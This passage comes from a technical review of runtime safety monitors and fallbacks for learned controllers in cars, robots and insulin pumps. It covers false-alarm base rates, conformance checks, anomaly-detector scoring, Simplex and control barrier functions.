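With both additions, the alarms came almost five steps ahead on average, out of a possible five. These results are good, but those in the last column come from a monitor that had already learned from the new condition, including from crashes in it. The middle column better indicates how the monitor would perform when it first meets a new condition. In that column, the monitor caught little more than half of the violations with five beams missing.

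The study also assumes that the safety requirement is known and fixed, and that the monitor knows the map, the system's state and the obstacles without error. In the hallway, the controller lost part of its lidar data while the monitor still had the exact positions of the car and the walls. Lin and colleagues make this assumption openly, to separate monitoring from perception. On a real car, the monitor would usually depend on the same sensors as the controller. In the Tempe crash, a monitor that relied on the software's mistaken predictions of the woman's path would have raised no alarm until it was nearly too late.

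A monitor's usefulness also depends on which requirement it checks. A collision monitor would probably have raised no alarm when Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, because the cars were not about to hit anyone.

Other predictive monitors work without perfect knowledge. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor on successful and failed robot runs to forecast from images where a proposed action will lead. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk of a collision from the internal outputs of a driving network. Braking to a standstill whenever the estimated risk was high cut one network's collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7% in simulated scenarios designed to be dangerous.

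High scores for failure prediction can be misleading. Failed robot runs often last longer than successful ones, so a monitor can score well just by reacting to elapsed time. *EgoOddball* (2026) cites a study, RESCUE, in which a simple counter of the robot's action chunks separated failures from successes perfectly. When the same study limited another monitor to the early part of each run, that monitor's score fell from 0.979 to 0.637, where 0.5 is chance.

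### Is novelty a good danger signal?

Many designers treat novelty as a danger signal and have the system stop using the learned component's output when an input looks unfamiliar, an approach Lin and Lee call "detect and abstain". The main argument for it, made by Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, is that the claims in a safety case apply only within the operational design domain, so a system must detect when it has left that domain. A car developed for Europe might handle a Chinese traffic sign correctly, but nobody has shown that it will. A novelty monitor also doesn't need a list of dangers, so it can react to a hazard that nobody anticipated.

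Some measurements support this view. In the braking study, all 92 runs with heavy rain triggered an alarm. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) compared several prediction methods on wine quality data, and the martingale grew fastest for the method that lost the most accuracy from the change. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes a monitor that gives a warning when a traffic sign classifier's internal activity matches no pattern from training. It gave warnings for 4.58% of ordinary test images, and the classifier misclassified 54.54% of those.

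Critics reply that models often fail on familiar inputs and succeed on unfamiliar ones. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested how much a perfect novelty detector would help. They ran two kinds of image classifier on 27 test sets that mixed familiar and unfamiliar images, and simulated the detector by using the known labels for which images were unfamiliar. Even when the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most cases, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones.

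Detectors also often reject unfamiliar inputs that the model would have handled correctly. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of images by a factor of two, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. A detector that rejected all the brightened images would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one.

In closed-loop systems, too, unfamiliar inputs do not always lead to failure. Lin and colleagues trained a network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. Under many of these settings, the cart moved very differently than it had in training, but the pole stayed up. In a second experiment, Cai and Koutsoukos used lines painted on the road to try to mislead a self-driving network. The monitor raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69.

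Engineers should judge a monitor by the failures it catches, not the novelty it detects, as the critics argue. Guérin and colleagues found that the two tests rank monitors differently, so a developer who chose by novelty scores could pick the wrong one. A novelty monitor that caught about nine errors in ten would still be valuable as a first line of defence, but the real monitors they tested fell well short of that. One simple design caught 75% of errors on average, or 77% after the researchers removed misclassified images from its training data, and about two-thirds of its alarms were correct.

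Predictive monitors cannot simply replace novelty monitors either. Lin and colleagues' monitor performs well when its picture of the surroundings is accurate, and unfamiliar camera images are a common cause of errors in that picture. A car could reasonably use both, with the novelty monitor indicating when to distrust the forecast. This would not solve the other problem Lin and Lee raise, that abstaining is also risky when nobody is there to take over, since a car at freeway speed still has to be steered. Lin and Lee would prefer to correct the input where possible, for example by removing noise from an image.

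### False alarms and the base rate

Both families have trouble with rare hazards. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of safe minutes, and that one minute of driving in a million is hazardous. In a million minutes:

- true alarms: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99
- false alarms: 999,999 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- share of alarms that are right: 0.99 / 1,001 ≈ 0.1%

Only about one alarm in a thousand is correct. Catching every hazard would barely change this figure, because nearly all the alarms come from safe minutes. For half of the alarms to be correct, the monitor could raise only about one false alarm per million minutes, or nearly two years of continuous driving.

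Experiments tend to understate the share of alarms that would be false in deployment, because they contain so many hazards. Xiong and colleagues tested their monitor on recorded drives, where about 8% of one network's planned paths came too close to another road user. With the threshold set to catch half of these paths, 63% of the alarms were right. In the simulated dangerous scenarios, where about half of the cases were hazardous, 95% were right. These figures imply a false alarm in roughly 2.6% of safe cases in both tests, so the improvement came from the higher share of hazards and hardly at all from a more selective monitor. If only one path in 10,000 were dangerous, about one in 500 of the same monitor's alarms would be right.

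Small tests also cannot show that false alarms are rare enough. For zero false alarms in 108 braking runs, the formula for rare events gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 2.8% per run. A typical run lasted about seven seconds, so the true rate could still be as high as one false alarm every four minutes.

Repeated checks make the problem worse. If the 0.1% false-alarm rate applied to each check instead of each minute, and the monitor made ten independent checks a second, 45% of safe minutes would contain a false alarm. Only about one in 450,000 minutes with an alarm would be hazardous. A martingale avoids this because its guarantee covers every check in the run, but the guarantee holds only if the data are exchangeable.

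Engineers can also reduce false alarms by requiring two monitors to agree. If each had the error rates in the example and their errors were independent, the pair would raise a false alarm once in a million minutes, and about half of its alarms would be correct. It would still catch 98% of hazards. In practice, errors tend to coincide. For example, checking successive frames helps little when a strange-looking road sign stays in view for a second or more. If the second monitor repeated half of the first one's false alarms, only about one joint alarm in 500 would be correct. A novelty monitor and a predictive monitor are more likely to make different errors, although a faulty camera could cause errors in both.

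Alarm fatigue reduces the number of hazards that people prevent, even though the share of alarms that are right stays the same. At the original rates, a fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 12 hours a day, would produce about two true alarms and 2,160 false ones daily. If staff learn that almost every alarm is false and act on only one in ten, without being able to tell which are real, they will respond to about 10% of the hazards, even though the monitor catches 99%.

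A monitor that is right once in a thousand alarms can still be worth having if the response causes little disruption. If each alarm makes a car drive more slowly for ten seconds, the false alarms add up to less than three hours of slow driving for each hazard caught. But if each alarm triggers hard braking, a thousand sudden stops could cause more crashes than they prevent. Uber added a one-second braking delay because of a similar concern.

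## Checking field behaviour against a model of certified behaviour

A partly blocked insulin pump might not trigger a novelty monitor, because high glucose after dinner is a familiar input. It might not trigger a predictive monitor either, because a forecast based on the pump's log counts insulin that never reached the body and so underestimates future glucose. The only sign of the blockage is that glucose falls less for each unit of insulin in the log.

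Engineers can detect this kind of change with a conformance check. They estimate the coefficients of a physical model of the plant from data recorded while the system worked properly, then estimate them again from field data. If the two sets of coefficients differ too much, the system no longer behaves like the one that passed certification. In the earlier phantom-meal example, one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 30 mg/dL. The pump logs 6 units but delivers 4, so the insulin lowers glucose by 120 mg/dL instead of 180. Dividing 120 by the 6 logged units gives 20 mg/dL per unit, a third less than before, although the dose and glucose readings look ordinary.

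### Recovering the coefficients

Maity and colleagues built a conformance check for automated insulin delivery. It treats the controller as a black box and needs only recorded inputs and outputs, some error-free data, and the form of the plant's equations. Their model is a linear version of the two-equation glucose model, with a third equation for insulin entering the blood:

- di/dt = −n·i + p₄·u₁
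- dx/dt = −p₁·x + p₂·(i − i_b)
- dG/dt = −G_b·x − p₃·G + u₂/V

Here, i is insulin in the blood, x is insulin in the tissue fluid and G is glucose, each measured as a difference from its starting value. u₁ is the insulin supplied, u₂ is the rate at which glucose from a meal arrives, and i_b is a resting insulin level. The p's have different meanings from those in the earlier model. The sensor measures only G, so the method has to infer the rest.

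It does this with a recurrent neural network, which carries its state from one time step to the next. The network has one cell per equation, and one cell feeds into another only if its variable appears in the other's equation. The cell for G therefore receives x and the meal, but not i. The connection weights correspond to the model's coefficients, and training adjusts them until the network's glucose curve matches the recorded one.

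The network works in discrete steps, so the sensor has to sample often enough. Maity and colleagues' proof requires a sampling interval τ ≤ √(2Ψ)/a, where Ψ is the allowed relative error and a is the model's fastest rate, here about 0.14 per minute. With one reading a minute, the error can be as low as 1%. With a reading every five minutes, which is more typical of these systems, the proof guarantees only an error below about 25%.

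Another problem, which faster sampling would not solve, is that the glucose curve alone can't determine both p₂ and G_b. Doubling p₂ doubles x, and halving G_b then leaves the product G_b·x unchanged, so both sets of coefficients produce exactly the same curve. Maity and colleagues say that training leads to a unique solution, but these two coefficients don't have one unless something else fixes one of them.

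### The accepted interval

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. A formula compares a signal with a constant and states whether the comparison must hold always, eventually, or until something else happens. A typical formula is "Always, glucose is above 70 mg/dL." The robustness score works as it did for distances in the predictive monitor described earlier. For this formula, it is the lowest glucose reading minus 70, so a recording with a low of 82 scores 12, and one with a low of 61 scores −9.

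Maity and colleagues apply the same logic to the coefficients. Their requirement is that no coefficient may ever differ from its certified value by more than 1%:

- ρ = (largest relative deviation among the seven coefficients) − 0.01

They reverse the usual sign, so a higher ρ means a larger departure from certified behaviour.

The UVA/Padova simulator was run without faults on 12 combinations of insulin dose and meal, six for training and six for testing. Subtracting the average training score from each test score left residues between −0.0168 and 0.0328. Widening this range at each end by 0.0048, the fourth-smallest residue, gave an accepted interval of [−0.0216, 0.0376].

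### The simulated blockages

They then simulated a cartridge fault that holds back part of the insulin and releases it later, with and without a phantom meal. The paper gives no unit for the time until release, which is presumably in minutes.

| Insulin held back | Time until release | Score, blockage alone | Score, with phantom meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 150 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 40% | 120 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
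| 80% | 90 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 70% | 70 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 60% | 50 | 0.35 | 0.58 |

All ten scores are far above 0.0376. In the runs with only a blockage, glucose never violated the 70 mg/dL safety rule, so a monitor checking only that rule would have raised no alarm.

The scores are little help in identifying the fault, and the individual coefficients can mislead someone trying to locate it. Holding back 20% of the insulin scored about the same as holding back 80%. In the run with the lowest score, the estimate of V, the volume that glucose spreads through, fell by 28%, from 199.6 to 143.4. The estimate of p₄, which governs how much of the supplied insulin appears in the blood, barely moved from its certified value of 0.05, although the simulated fault was in insulin delivery.

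The comparison also contains a mistake. The interval applies to scores after the training average, roughly 0.05, has been subtracted, but several of the blockage scores match the formula only without that subtraction. Without it, the six error-free test runs score between 0.04 and 0.09, and five of them would fall outside the interval. The verdicts on the blockages still hold, because even the lowest blockage score is about three times the highest error-free score.

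### What twelve runs can support

The separation is clear, but only in simulation and for one virtual body. Maity and colleagues did not score any new error-free runs, so they did not measure a false-alarm rate. All ten fault runs used 7.5 units of insulin and a 20-gram meal, which is less insulin per gram than in any of the 12 error-free runs. Without an error-free run of the same combination, it's hard to know how much of the deviation came from the fault. Some of the error-free combinations are also strange, such as 28 units for a 20-gram meal, which would need only 2 units at the ratio in the phantom-meal example.

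Maity and colleagues chose their margin by conformal inference, aiming for 95% confidence. In the standard version, split conformal prediction, the developer sets aside m error-free cases, scores them and sorts the scores. *Multi Split Conformal Prediction* (2021) gives the rank of the score to use as the threshold, which for 95% is 0.95·(m + 1), rounded up. A new error-free case then exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time. But the rank cannot be higher than the number of cases:

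- 0.95·(m + 1) ≤ m, so m ≥ 19

With six cases, the formula would require the seventh-smallest score, which doesn't exist. Maity and colleagues got the fourth-smallest because they halved the six test runs before applying the formula, which would make sense only if they had started from all 12 runs.

Six cases can at most support a threshold at the largest score, which a new error-free case would exceed with a probability of up to one in seven. If the check ran once a day, that would allow one false alarm a week on average. The added margin may make the real rate much lower, but six cases are too few to show that.

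Nineteen cases are also a bare minimum, because the 95% is an average over all the sets of cases the developer might have drawn. By a theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a particular set of 19 has up to a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) of giving a threshold that covers less than 90% of new cases. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) shows that a developer needs 1,806 cases to be 95% sure of coverage within one percentage point of the target. In field data from one patient, each day's readings depend on the previous day's, and *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) shows that coverage for such data can fall below the target by an additional margin.

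### SPIE-AD

Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, present a successor called SPIE-AD and eight benchmarks to test it on. Papernotes' *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, a third-party summary of the paper, describes how it works:

1. Cut the recording into windows. For each window, list the products of the measured variables up to a chosen order, and find equations that fit the data with only a few of these terms. Three variables and second-order products give ten candidate terms.
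2. Use a neural network to refine the coefficients within a fixed band around the first estimate, until the equations reproduce the recording.
3. Compare the coefficients with those from normal windows, using a conformal interval set from normal data alone.

SPIE-AD needs less prior knowledge of the physics than the 2023 method because it selects the terms from the data, but it still assumes that a few terms are enough.

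The usual measure of success is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of abnormal points caught) and is high only if both are high. Papernotes gives these results, out of 100:

| Benchmark | Data | SPIE-AD | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, UAVEMA | Simulated | 96.5 | 36.0 |
| Drone, UAVSimG | Simulated | 94.2 | 64.3 |
| Aircraft, F8Stuck | Simulated | 92.0 | 80.3 |
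| Insulin cartridge fault | Simulated | 91.5 | 13.8 |
| Blocked tube in a Medtronic system | Real | 70.0 | 57.9 |
| Epileptic seizures | Real | 69.0 | 33.1 |

The real blockage data matter most here, and on them SPIE-AD's lead over the best competing method shrinks from 78 points to 12. If precision and recall were both 70%, the check would miss three in ten abnormal data points, and three in ten alarms would be false.

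The benchmarks also favour SPIE-AD. Banerjee and Gupta wanted cases in which the relations between variables change while the variables themselves look normal, and a method that tracks relations should perform best on those. They report that SPIE-AD also performed best on six other real-world datasets, which is better evidence because those datasets were not designed around this idea.

### How researchers score anomaly detectors

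Banerjee and Gupta also argue that many published scores in this field are inflated, and their case here is strong. They mainly criticise point adjustment, a scoring rule that counts a whole abnormal stretch of data as detected if the detector flags any point in it.

Suppose a recording of 1,000 points contains one abnormal stretch of 100, and a detector flags 3% of all points at random. It will flag about 27 normal points and 3 abnormal ones, for an F1 of about 5 out of 100. But it has a 95% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of flagging at least one abnormal point. If it does, point adjustment counts all 100 abnormal points as detected, and the F1 rises to 88. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives an example in which the adjustment raises the score of the same predictions from 32 to 85.

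The rule is sensible in that one alert during an incident may be enough for someone to react. But it gives an alert at the very end the same credit as an earlier one, even though it may then be too late to react.

The other practice is to choose the alarm threshold using labelled test data, which nobody has in operation. In *The Threshold Paradox*, Cools, Stassin and Mahmoudi make the same objection to research on detecting faulty products in factory images.

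To show how much these practices matter, Banerjee and Gupta wrote a detector that involves no training. According to Papernotes, it compares simple statistics of each window, such as the mean and standard deviation, with those of a normal window, and raises an alarm if they differ by more than a set percentage. With both practices allowed, it matched or beat the published learning methods. High scores obtained with these practices therefore don't show that a detector has learned anything useful.

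Newer measures are better, but random guessing can still score well on some of them. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested random detectors on six benchmarks and found that a single random run did not score well on any of the replacement measures, but the best of several runs did on some. On affiliation-F1, for example, the best of three random attempts reached at least 90% of the best real detector's score on a quarter of the series. Measures based on precision and recall were much less vulnerable to this.

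### Are unknown unknowns out-of-distribution?

Banerjee and Gupta state that unknown unknowns "are not out-of-distribution", because the system's dynamics change without any shift in the data. This is true only for each variable considered separately.

Suppose x and y each follow a standard bell curve, with a correlation of 0.9 in the certified data and −0.9 after a fault. The histogram of each variable stays the same, but the standard deviation of x − y rises from √(2 − 1.8), about 0.45, to √(2 + 1.8), about 1.95. In the certified data, 1.5 and −1.5 are both common values, but the pair (1.5, −1.5) has a difference of 3, which is 6.7 standard deviations from the mean. A monitor that looks at both variables together can flag this pair as out-of-distribution.

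According to Papernotes, Banerjee and Gupta supported their claim with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. In its usual form, this test compares the distribution of one variable in two samples, so it cannot detect a flipped correlation. Their definition of an unknown unknown also leaves out a lot, such as a kind of road flood that no engineer had imagined, because the flood would change the camera images.

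Many of the detectors that did badly on the benchmarks look at several variables together, so in principle they could have caught the change. Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026), in *PIA*, offer a plausible reason such detectors fail. In a water network, most of the variation comes from daily demand and from pumps switching on and off, and a learned detector mainly models that variation. A false reading can be tiny by comparison but still be a very large departure from a physical relation that normally barely varies, such as the pressure a pump adds at a given flow.

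A language model agent wrote such relations for a water network and tested them against normal data. The resulting detector scored an F1 of 87.8 on a benchmark of attacks, compared with 50.4 for the best of six conventional detectors. Most of the gain was in recall, because the conventional detectors stopped detecting attacks once the attackers started to conceal them.

### Unannounced meals in five patients

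Ngabonziza and colleagues, from the same university group, also tried to detect a change in use on real patient data by looking for meals that users had not announced. They combined glucose and insulin readings into greyscale images, using a relation derived from the two-equation model. They then trained a small image classifier for each patient, rather than comparing coefficients with certified values.

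The data came from an earlier trial of an automated insulin system, in which 12 people completed every session. Only five of them had enough snacks without an insulin dose (7 to 18 each). One class of images covered the time from 30 minutes before a snack to two hours after it, and the other covered the next two and a half hours.

| Patient | Snacks | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 66% | 60 |
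| 2 | 11 | 60% | 65 |
| 3 | 18 | 60% | 58 |
| 4 | 7 | 69% | 62 |
| 5 | 8 | 64% | 62 |

Both classes were the same size, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier did better, but not by enough to be useful in a pump. If it misclassified 36% of periods without a meal and checked consecutive 2.5-hour periods, it would raise three or four false alarms a day. It also needs data from up to two hours after the snack, when much of the glucose has already entered the blood.

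Even these results may be too favourable. The researchers made between 210 and 530 images per class from each patient's few snacks, and they don't say whether they kept all the images from one snack together when they split the data into training and test sets. If they didn't, the classifier may partly have been recognising snacks from its training data.

### How unknown can the fault be?

A conformance check is attractive because it needs no description of the fault. The insulin cartridge fault belonged in the unknown / unknown cell of the error lattice before it first occurred, yet a conformance check could still have reacted to it. But Maity and colleagues already knew about the fault when they simulated it, and they chose a model in which it would show up. In a stricter test, someone else would choose the faults after the team had fixed the model and the interval.

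An engineer doesn't always have to supply the plant's physics. When Ruzbahani and colleagues removed the signal names and cut the plant's description to one sentence, the agent worked out most of the physical structure from normal data, and its detector still scored 85.8. When the agent had the full description but no data to test its ideas on, the score fell by 28 points. These results weaken the objection that engineers who can write down a plant's equations already know most of what could go wrong.

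To be detected, the fault must still disturb a relation between recorded signals. In one attack on the water network, the attackers altered a tank's level reading on its way to the controller, while the level reported to the operators stayed in its normal range. Every detector, including the agent's, flagged this attack only around one brief disturbance.

I think the more serious difficulty is that a healthy plant changes too.

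Hard exercise can double a person's sensitivity to insulin. If the fit put that whole change into one coefficient, the score would be 0.99, well above the score for every simulated blockage. An interval wide enough to accept exercise would also accept all ten blockages, and a narrow one would raise an alarm after every hard workout. That alarm would have some use, since doubled sensitivity is dangerous, but the user would still need to know the cause, because a blockage requires new tubing and someone who has just exercised may need to eat.

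### Driving

In *Detection of Unknown Errors in Human-Centered Systems*, Maity, Banerjee and Gupta (2024) set up the same check for an aircraft's pitch control and for a car stopping behind a stationary car. In the car example, the fault is a security flaw that alters the controller's code. Three equations for acceleration, speed and position describe the car and its controller together, so altered code could change the equations' coefficients even if the car itself were working properly.

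Computing speed is unlikely to be the obstacle. *Fast Online Digital Twinning on FPGA for Mission Critical Applications* (2025) reports re-estimating the model of an F-8 Crusader aircraft in under a second on a specialised chip, in simulation. A car also produces informative data quickly. One firm press of the brakes shows how strongly the car slows for a given command, whereas a dose of insulin takes hours to show its full effect. A conformance check could therefore be suited to detecting worn brakes, a slippery road or a steering fault.

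Such a check would have done little about the driving failures described earlier. In Tempe, the car moved as its equations predicted, but the software wrongly predicted where a pedestrian would go. The Waymo cars that passed school buses also steered and accelerated exactly as commanded. No physical law determines how long a car should wait for a bus, or how a camera image relates to the right label. Ngabonziza and colleagues plan to adapt their image method to autonomous cars, but say they must first define what counts as a change in operation.

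## What the system does after an alarm

None of these monitors prevents harm on its own. For example, a conformance check that detects a blocked insulin tube does not clear the blockage. The system also needs a fallback, a simpler behaviour it switches to when its main controller may be unsafe. The alarm must come early enough for the fallback to work.

### The time budget

For a car travelling at speed v, with a delay t between the alarm and the start of braking, and a deceleration a:

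- stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

At 15 m/s (about 34 mph), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car travels 7.5 metres before it starts braking and another 18.75 metres before it stops, or about 26 metres in total. If the obstacle is closer than that when the alarm sounds, braking cannot prevent the collision but can make it less severe. If the alarm sounds at 20 metres, the car hits the obstacle at 8.7 m/s, with a third of its original kinetic energy.

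On a wet road that halves the deceleration, the same car needs 45 metres to stop, and at 30 m/s on a dry road it needs 90. The rain monitor described earlier had an average detection delay of almost a second, which would add nearly 15 metres at 15 m/s. Designers can get earlier alarms by lowering the threshold, but then more of the alarms will be false.

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) notes that how fast a system must respond depends on the physical process. Insulin delivery usually allows minutes or hours. *KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) calls the time left before a predicted hazard the mitigation deadline. A pump that forecasts low glucose in 30 minutes has six dosing cycles left, but if too much insulin is already in the body, the deadline has in effect passed.

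### The Simplex architecture

The best-known fallback design is Simplex, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper. According to Crenshaw (2008), it combines two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers safely and to update control software as it ran.

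A Simplex system has a main controller that nobody has verified, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that switches between them. The engineers also work out a recoverable set, which contains the states from which the simple controller can still bring the system back without breaking a safety limit. At each step:

1. The main controller proposes an action.
2. The decision module predicts the state that this action would lead to.
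3. If the predicted state is in the recoverable set, the action goes ahead.
4. If it isn't, the simple controller takes over immediately.
5. The main controller gets control back once the state is well inside the set, so that the system doesn't keep switching back and forth.

If the predictions are right, the simple controller always takes over in time, because the previous check has already established that the present state is recoverable. This holds however badly the main controller behaves.

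In the braking example, the simple controller brakes fully, and the recoverable set at 15 m/s contains every gap of at least 26.25 metres. If the module checks every 0.1 seconds, the car travels 1.5 metres between checks. With a gap of 28 metres, one more step at the same speed leaves 26.5 metres, so the main controller stays in charge. At the next check, another step would leave 25 metres, which is outside the recoverable set, so the car brakes.

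The recoverable set is hard to compute exactly, so engineers estimate it. An overestimate makes the system unsafe, while an underestimate makes the simple controller take over when it doesn't need to.

### A test on a delivery robot

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested Simplex on a wheeled sidewalk-delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. They verified two simple steering controllers in advance. In simulation, they then reversed the main controller's steering commands for three seconds at a time. The robot stayed within the limit in all 4,000 runs, although the decision module looked only one step (0.05 seconds) ahead.

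The simulation used the same equations as the proof. The real robot did not behave exactly like them. The researchers drove it in circles of three sizes with faults at random moments, using each simple controller alone and then both together. Added up over these nine set-ups, the results were:

| Look-ahead | Takeovers by a simple controller | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
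| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The equations left out wheel slip and the motors' response time. A longer look-ahead makes up for this by triggering the switch earlier, but the researchers found the right value by trial, not by proof. A different surface or a heavier load might need another value, so this part of the safety argument is as vulnerable to distribution shift as any other test result.

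They also let a neural network that had learned from a human driver steer the robot around an urban test track, with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. In three runs, the robot strayed at most 0.41 metres, and the simple controllers took over about once per run for roughly a second. Fallbacks this brief would disrupt a delivery service very little, but three runs are too few to reveal rare failures.

### Shields and control barrier functions

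A shield leaves the main controller in charge and blocks or changes only its unsafe actions. A simple shield for an insulin pump might block every dose while glucose is below 70 mg/dL.

Control barrier functions extend this idea to actions that vary continuously, such as braking force. Engineers choose a function h(x) that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative in unsafe states. They describe the plant by dx/dt = f(x) + B(x)·u, where u is the action. In the form that *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses for its safety filter, h is a control barrier function if every state x satisfies:

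- max over allowed u of ∇h(x)·(f(x) + B(x)·u) ≥ −α·h(x)

The left side of the inequality is the rate at which h changes under the most favourable action, and α is a positive constant. The inequality lets h fall quickly while the system is far from danger, more slowly as it gets closer, and not at all at the boundary. At each step, a filter takes the main controller's proposed action and finds the closest allowed action that satisfies the inequality.

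Suppose a controller sets a car's speed v directly and must stay 5 metres from an obstacle at distance d. Then h = d − 5, which changes at a rate of −v, and the inequality becomes:

- v ≤ α·(d − 5)

With α = 0.4 per second, the limit is 15 m/s at 42.5 metres and 4 m/s at 15 metres. A car approaching at 15 m/s drives normally until 42.5 metres, then brakes at 6 m/s² at first and more gently afterwards. With α = 0.5, the filter would start braking at 35 metres but would need 7.5 m/s², more than the brakes in this example can deliver.

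In that case no available action satisfies the inequality. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, derive conditions that rule out such conflicts between safety and actuator limits, but only for linear systems. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) acknowledges that noise and modelling errors can also push a system out of the safe set. The inequality then requires h to rise, which brings the system back if some action can make h rise as required. Jäger and colleagues chose Simplex partly because filters can switch on and off rapidly near the boundary, which wears out actuators.

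### Correcting insulin doses

KnowSafe sits between an insulin algorithm and the pump, and replaces doses that would lead to a hazard. Two neural networks forecast glucose, one for the next 30 minutes and the other for the next two hours. If a forecast goes below 70 or above 180 mg/dL, a planning algorithm looks for a path that returns glucose to 120–150 mg/dL before the deadline, without requiring it to change faster than the body allows. Another network computes the doses. During training, it was penalised for breaking medical rules, which the researchers derived with STPA, the hazard analysis described earlier.

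Zhou and colleagues tested it with two insulin algorithms and 20 virtual patients. They injected faults and attacks, such as frozen glucose readings or a maximum dose. Without protection, 6,545 of the 17,640 runs became hazardous. They then repeated the hazardous runs with several safety systems.

| Safety system | Hazardous runs kept safe |
|---|---|
| Model of the body, looking one step ahead | 21.1% |
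| Medical rules only | 50.9% |
| Forecasting and planning without medical rules | 52.7% |
| One network that replaces the dose directly | 85.4% |
| KnowSafe | 92.8% |

The one-step model gave the least warning and performed worst, which supports early prediction. The paper's headline figure is that KnowSafe did at least 76% better than rules or data alone, a relative increase that amounts to about 40 percentage points.

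A fallback can also cause harm when nothing is wrong. Across 11,095 runs without a hazard, the network that directly replaced doses intervened in 96.9% and created a new hazard in 21.3%. KnowSafe intervened in 5.4% and created no new hazards.

These results apply to a narrow setting. Each run covered 12.5 hours overnight with no meals or exercise, and the test faults were of the same kinds as those in training. The final version of the paper, from 2025, still has no closed-loop test on patients, because the researchers considered one too dangerous. They checked the forecasts against two sets of patient records and found typical errors of about 6 and 8 mg/dL, but the records contained too few hazards to test anything else. The safety gains reported in later research on predictive monitoring for diabetes also come from closed-loop simulation.

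### Recovering from distribution shift

When the problem is an unfamiliar input, correcting the input can keep the main controller in use. Lin and Lee prefer this approach. In their method, SuperStAR, a program trained by reinforcement learning applies a series of corrections to the images. It chooses each correction based on how far the images still are from a reference set. The original network does not need retraining.

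SuperStAR corrected images to restore part of the accuracy that image classifiers had lost to bad weather and image corruption. A car would still need a fallback for the images that the corrections don't fix, though partial recovery may be enough for sorting photographs. Correcting images also doesn't address a change in the plant, such as weaker braking on a wet road.

### When stopping is not safe

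Many fallbacks stop the machine, but a stopped taxi can block an ambulance, and the cars that stopped during the San Francisco blackout added to the congestion. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, notes that an immediate stop can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. Stopping insulin delivery prevents an overdose, but glucose rises if the pump stays off for hours.

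Even a harmless stop can make a system useless. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) simulated a car whose learned software failed to detect an obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car crashed in all ten runs without a safety layer. With one, it never crashed, but it also never finished its route because each run ended when the car stopped. When the obstacle was beside the lane, the safety layer still stopped the car in nine of ten runs. Once the safety layer could use the learned software's estimate of where the lane was, the car finished its route in seven runs.

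The survey therefore recommends choosing the response with the lowest risk in the situation, such as slowing down, retreating or putting down a load. But the system then has to judge the situation correctly, which the Cruise taxi failed to do when it pulled over with a woman underneath it. More options also create more interactions. In Jäger and colleagues' tests with a half-second look-ahead, all three violations occurred when the robot had two simple controllers to switch between, rather than one.

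The first response has to be fast, so a reasonable compromise is to keep it simple and let a slower process with more information decide what to do next. For example, a driverless taxi could brake at once, then move out of the way only after checking that nobody is underneath it.

### Shared sensors

A verified controller can still fail if it relies on the same sensors as the main controller. Suppose each of two obstacle detectors misses one obstacle in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both detectors miss the same obstacle one time in a million. But if dirt on a shared lidar blinds both detectors to one obstacle in 10,000, the number of obstacles that both miss is about a hundred times higher.

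Bansal and colleagues prove a version of this point. Their safety layer has its own simple lidar-based detector, which is guaranteed to detect any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance. The guarantee fails if the safety layer uses any output that also feeds the learned detector. They let it use the lane estimate because obstacle detection doesn't depend on that estimate, and because a car that misjudges its lane is in danger anyway. However, in their test one end-to-end network produced both the lane estimate and the obstacle detections from the same cameras and lidar, so glare or dirt could affect both. The guarantee also requires working sensors and stationary obstacles.

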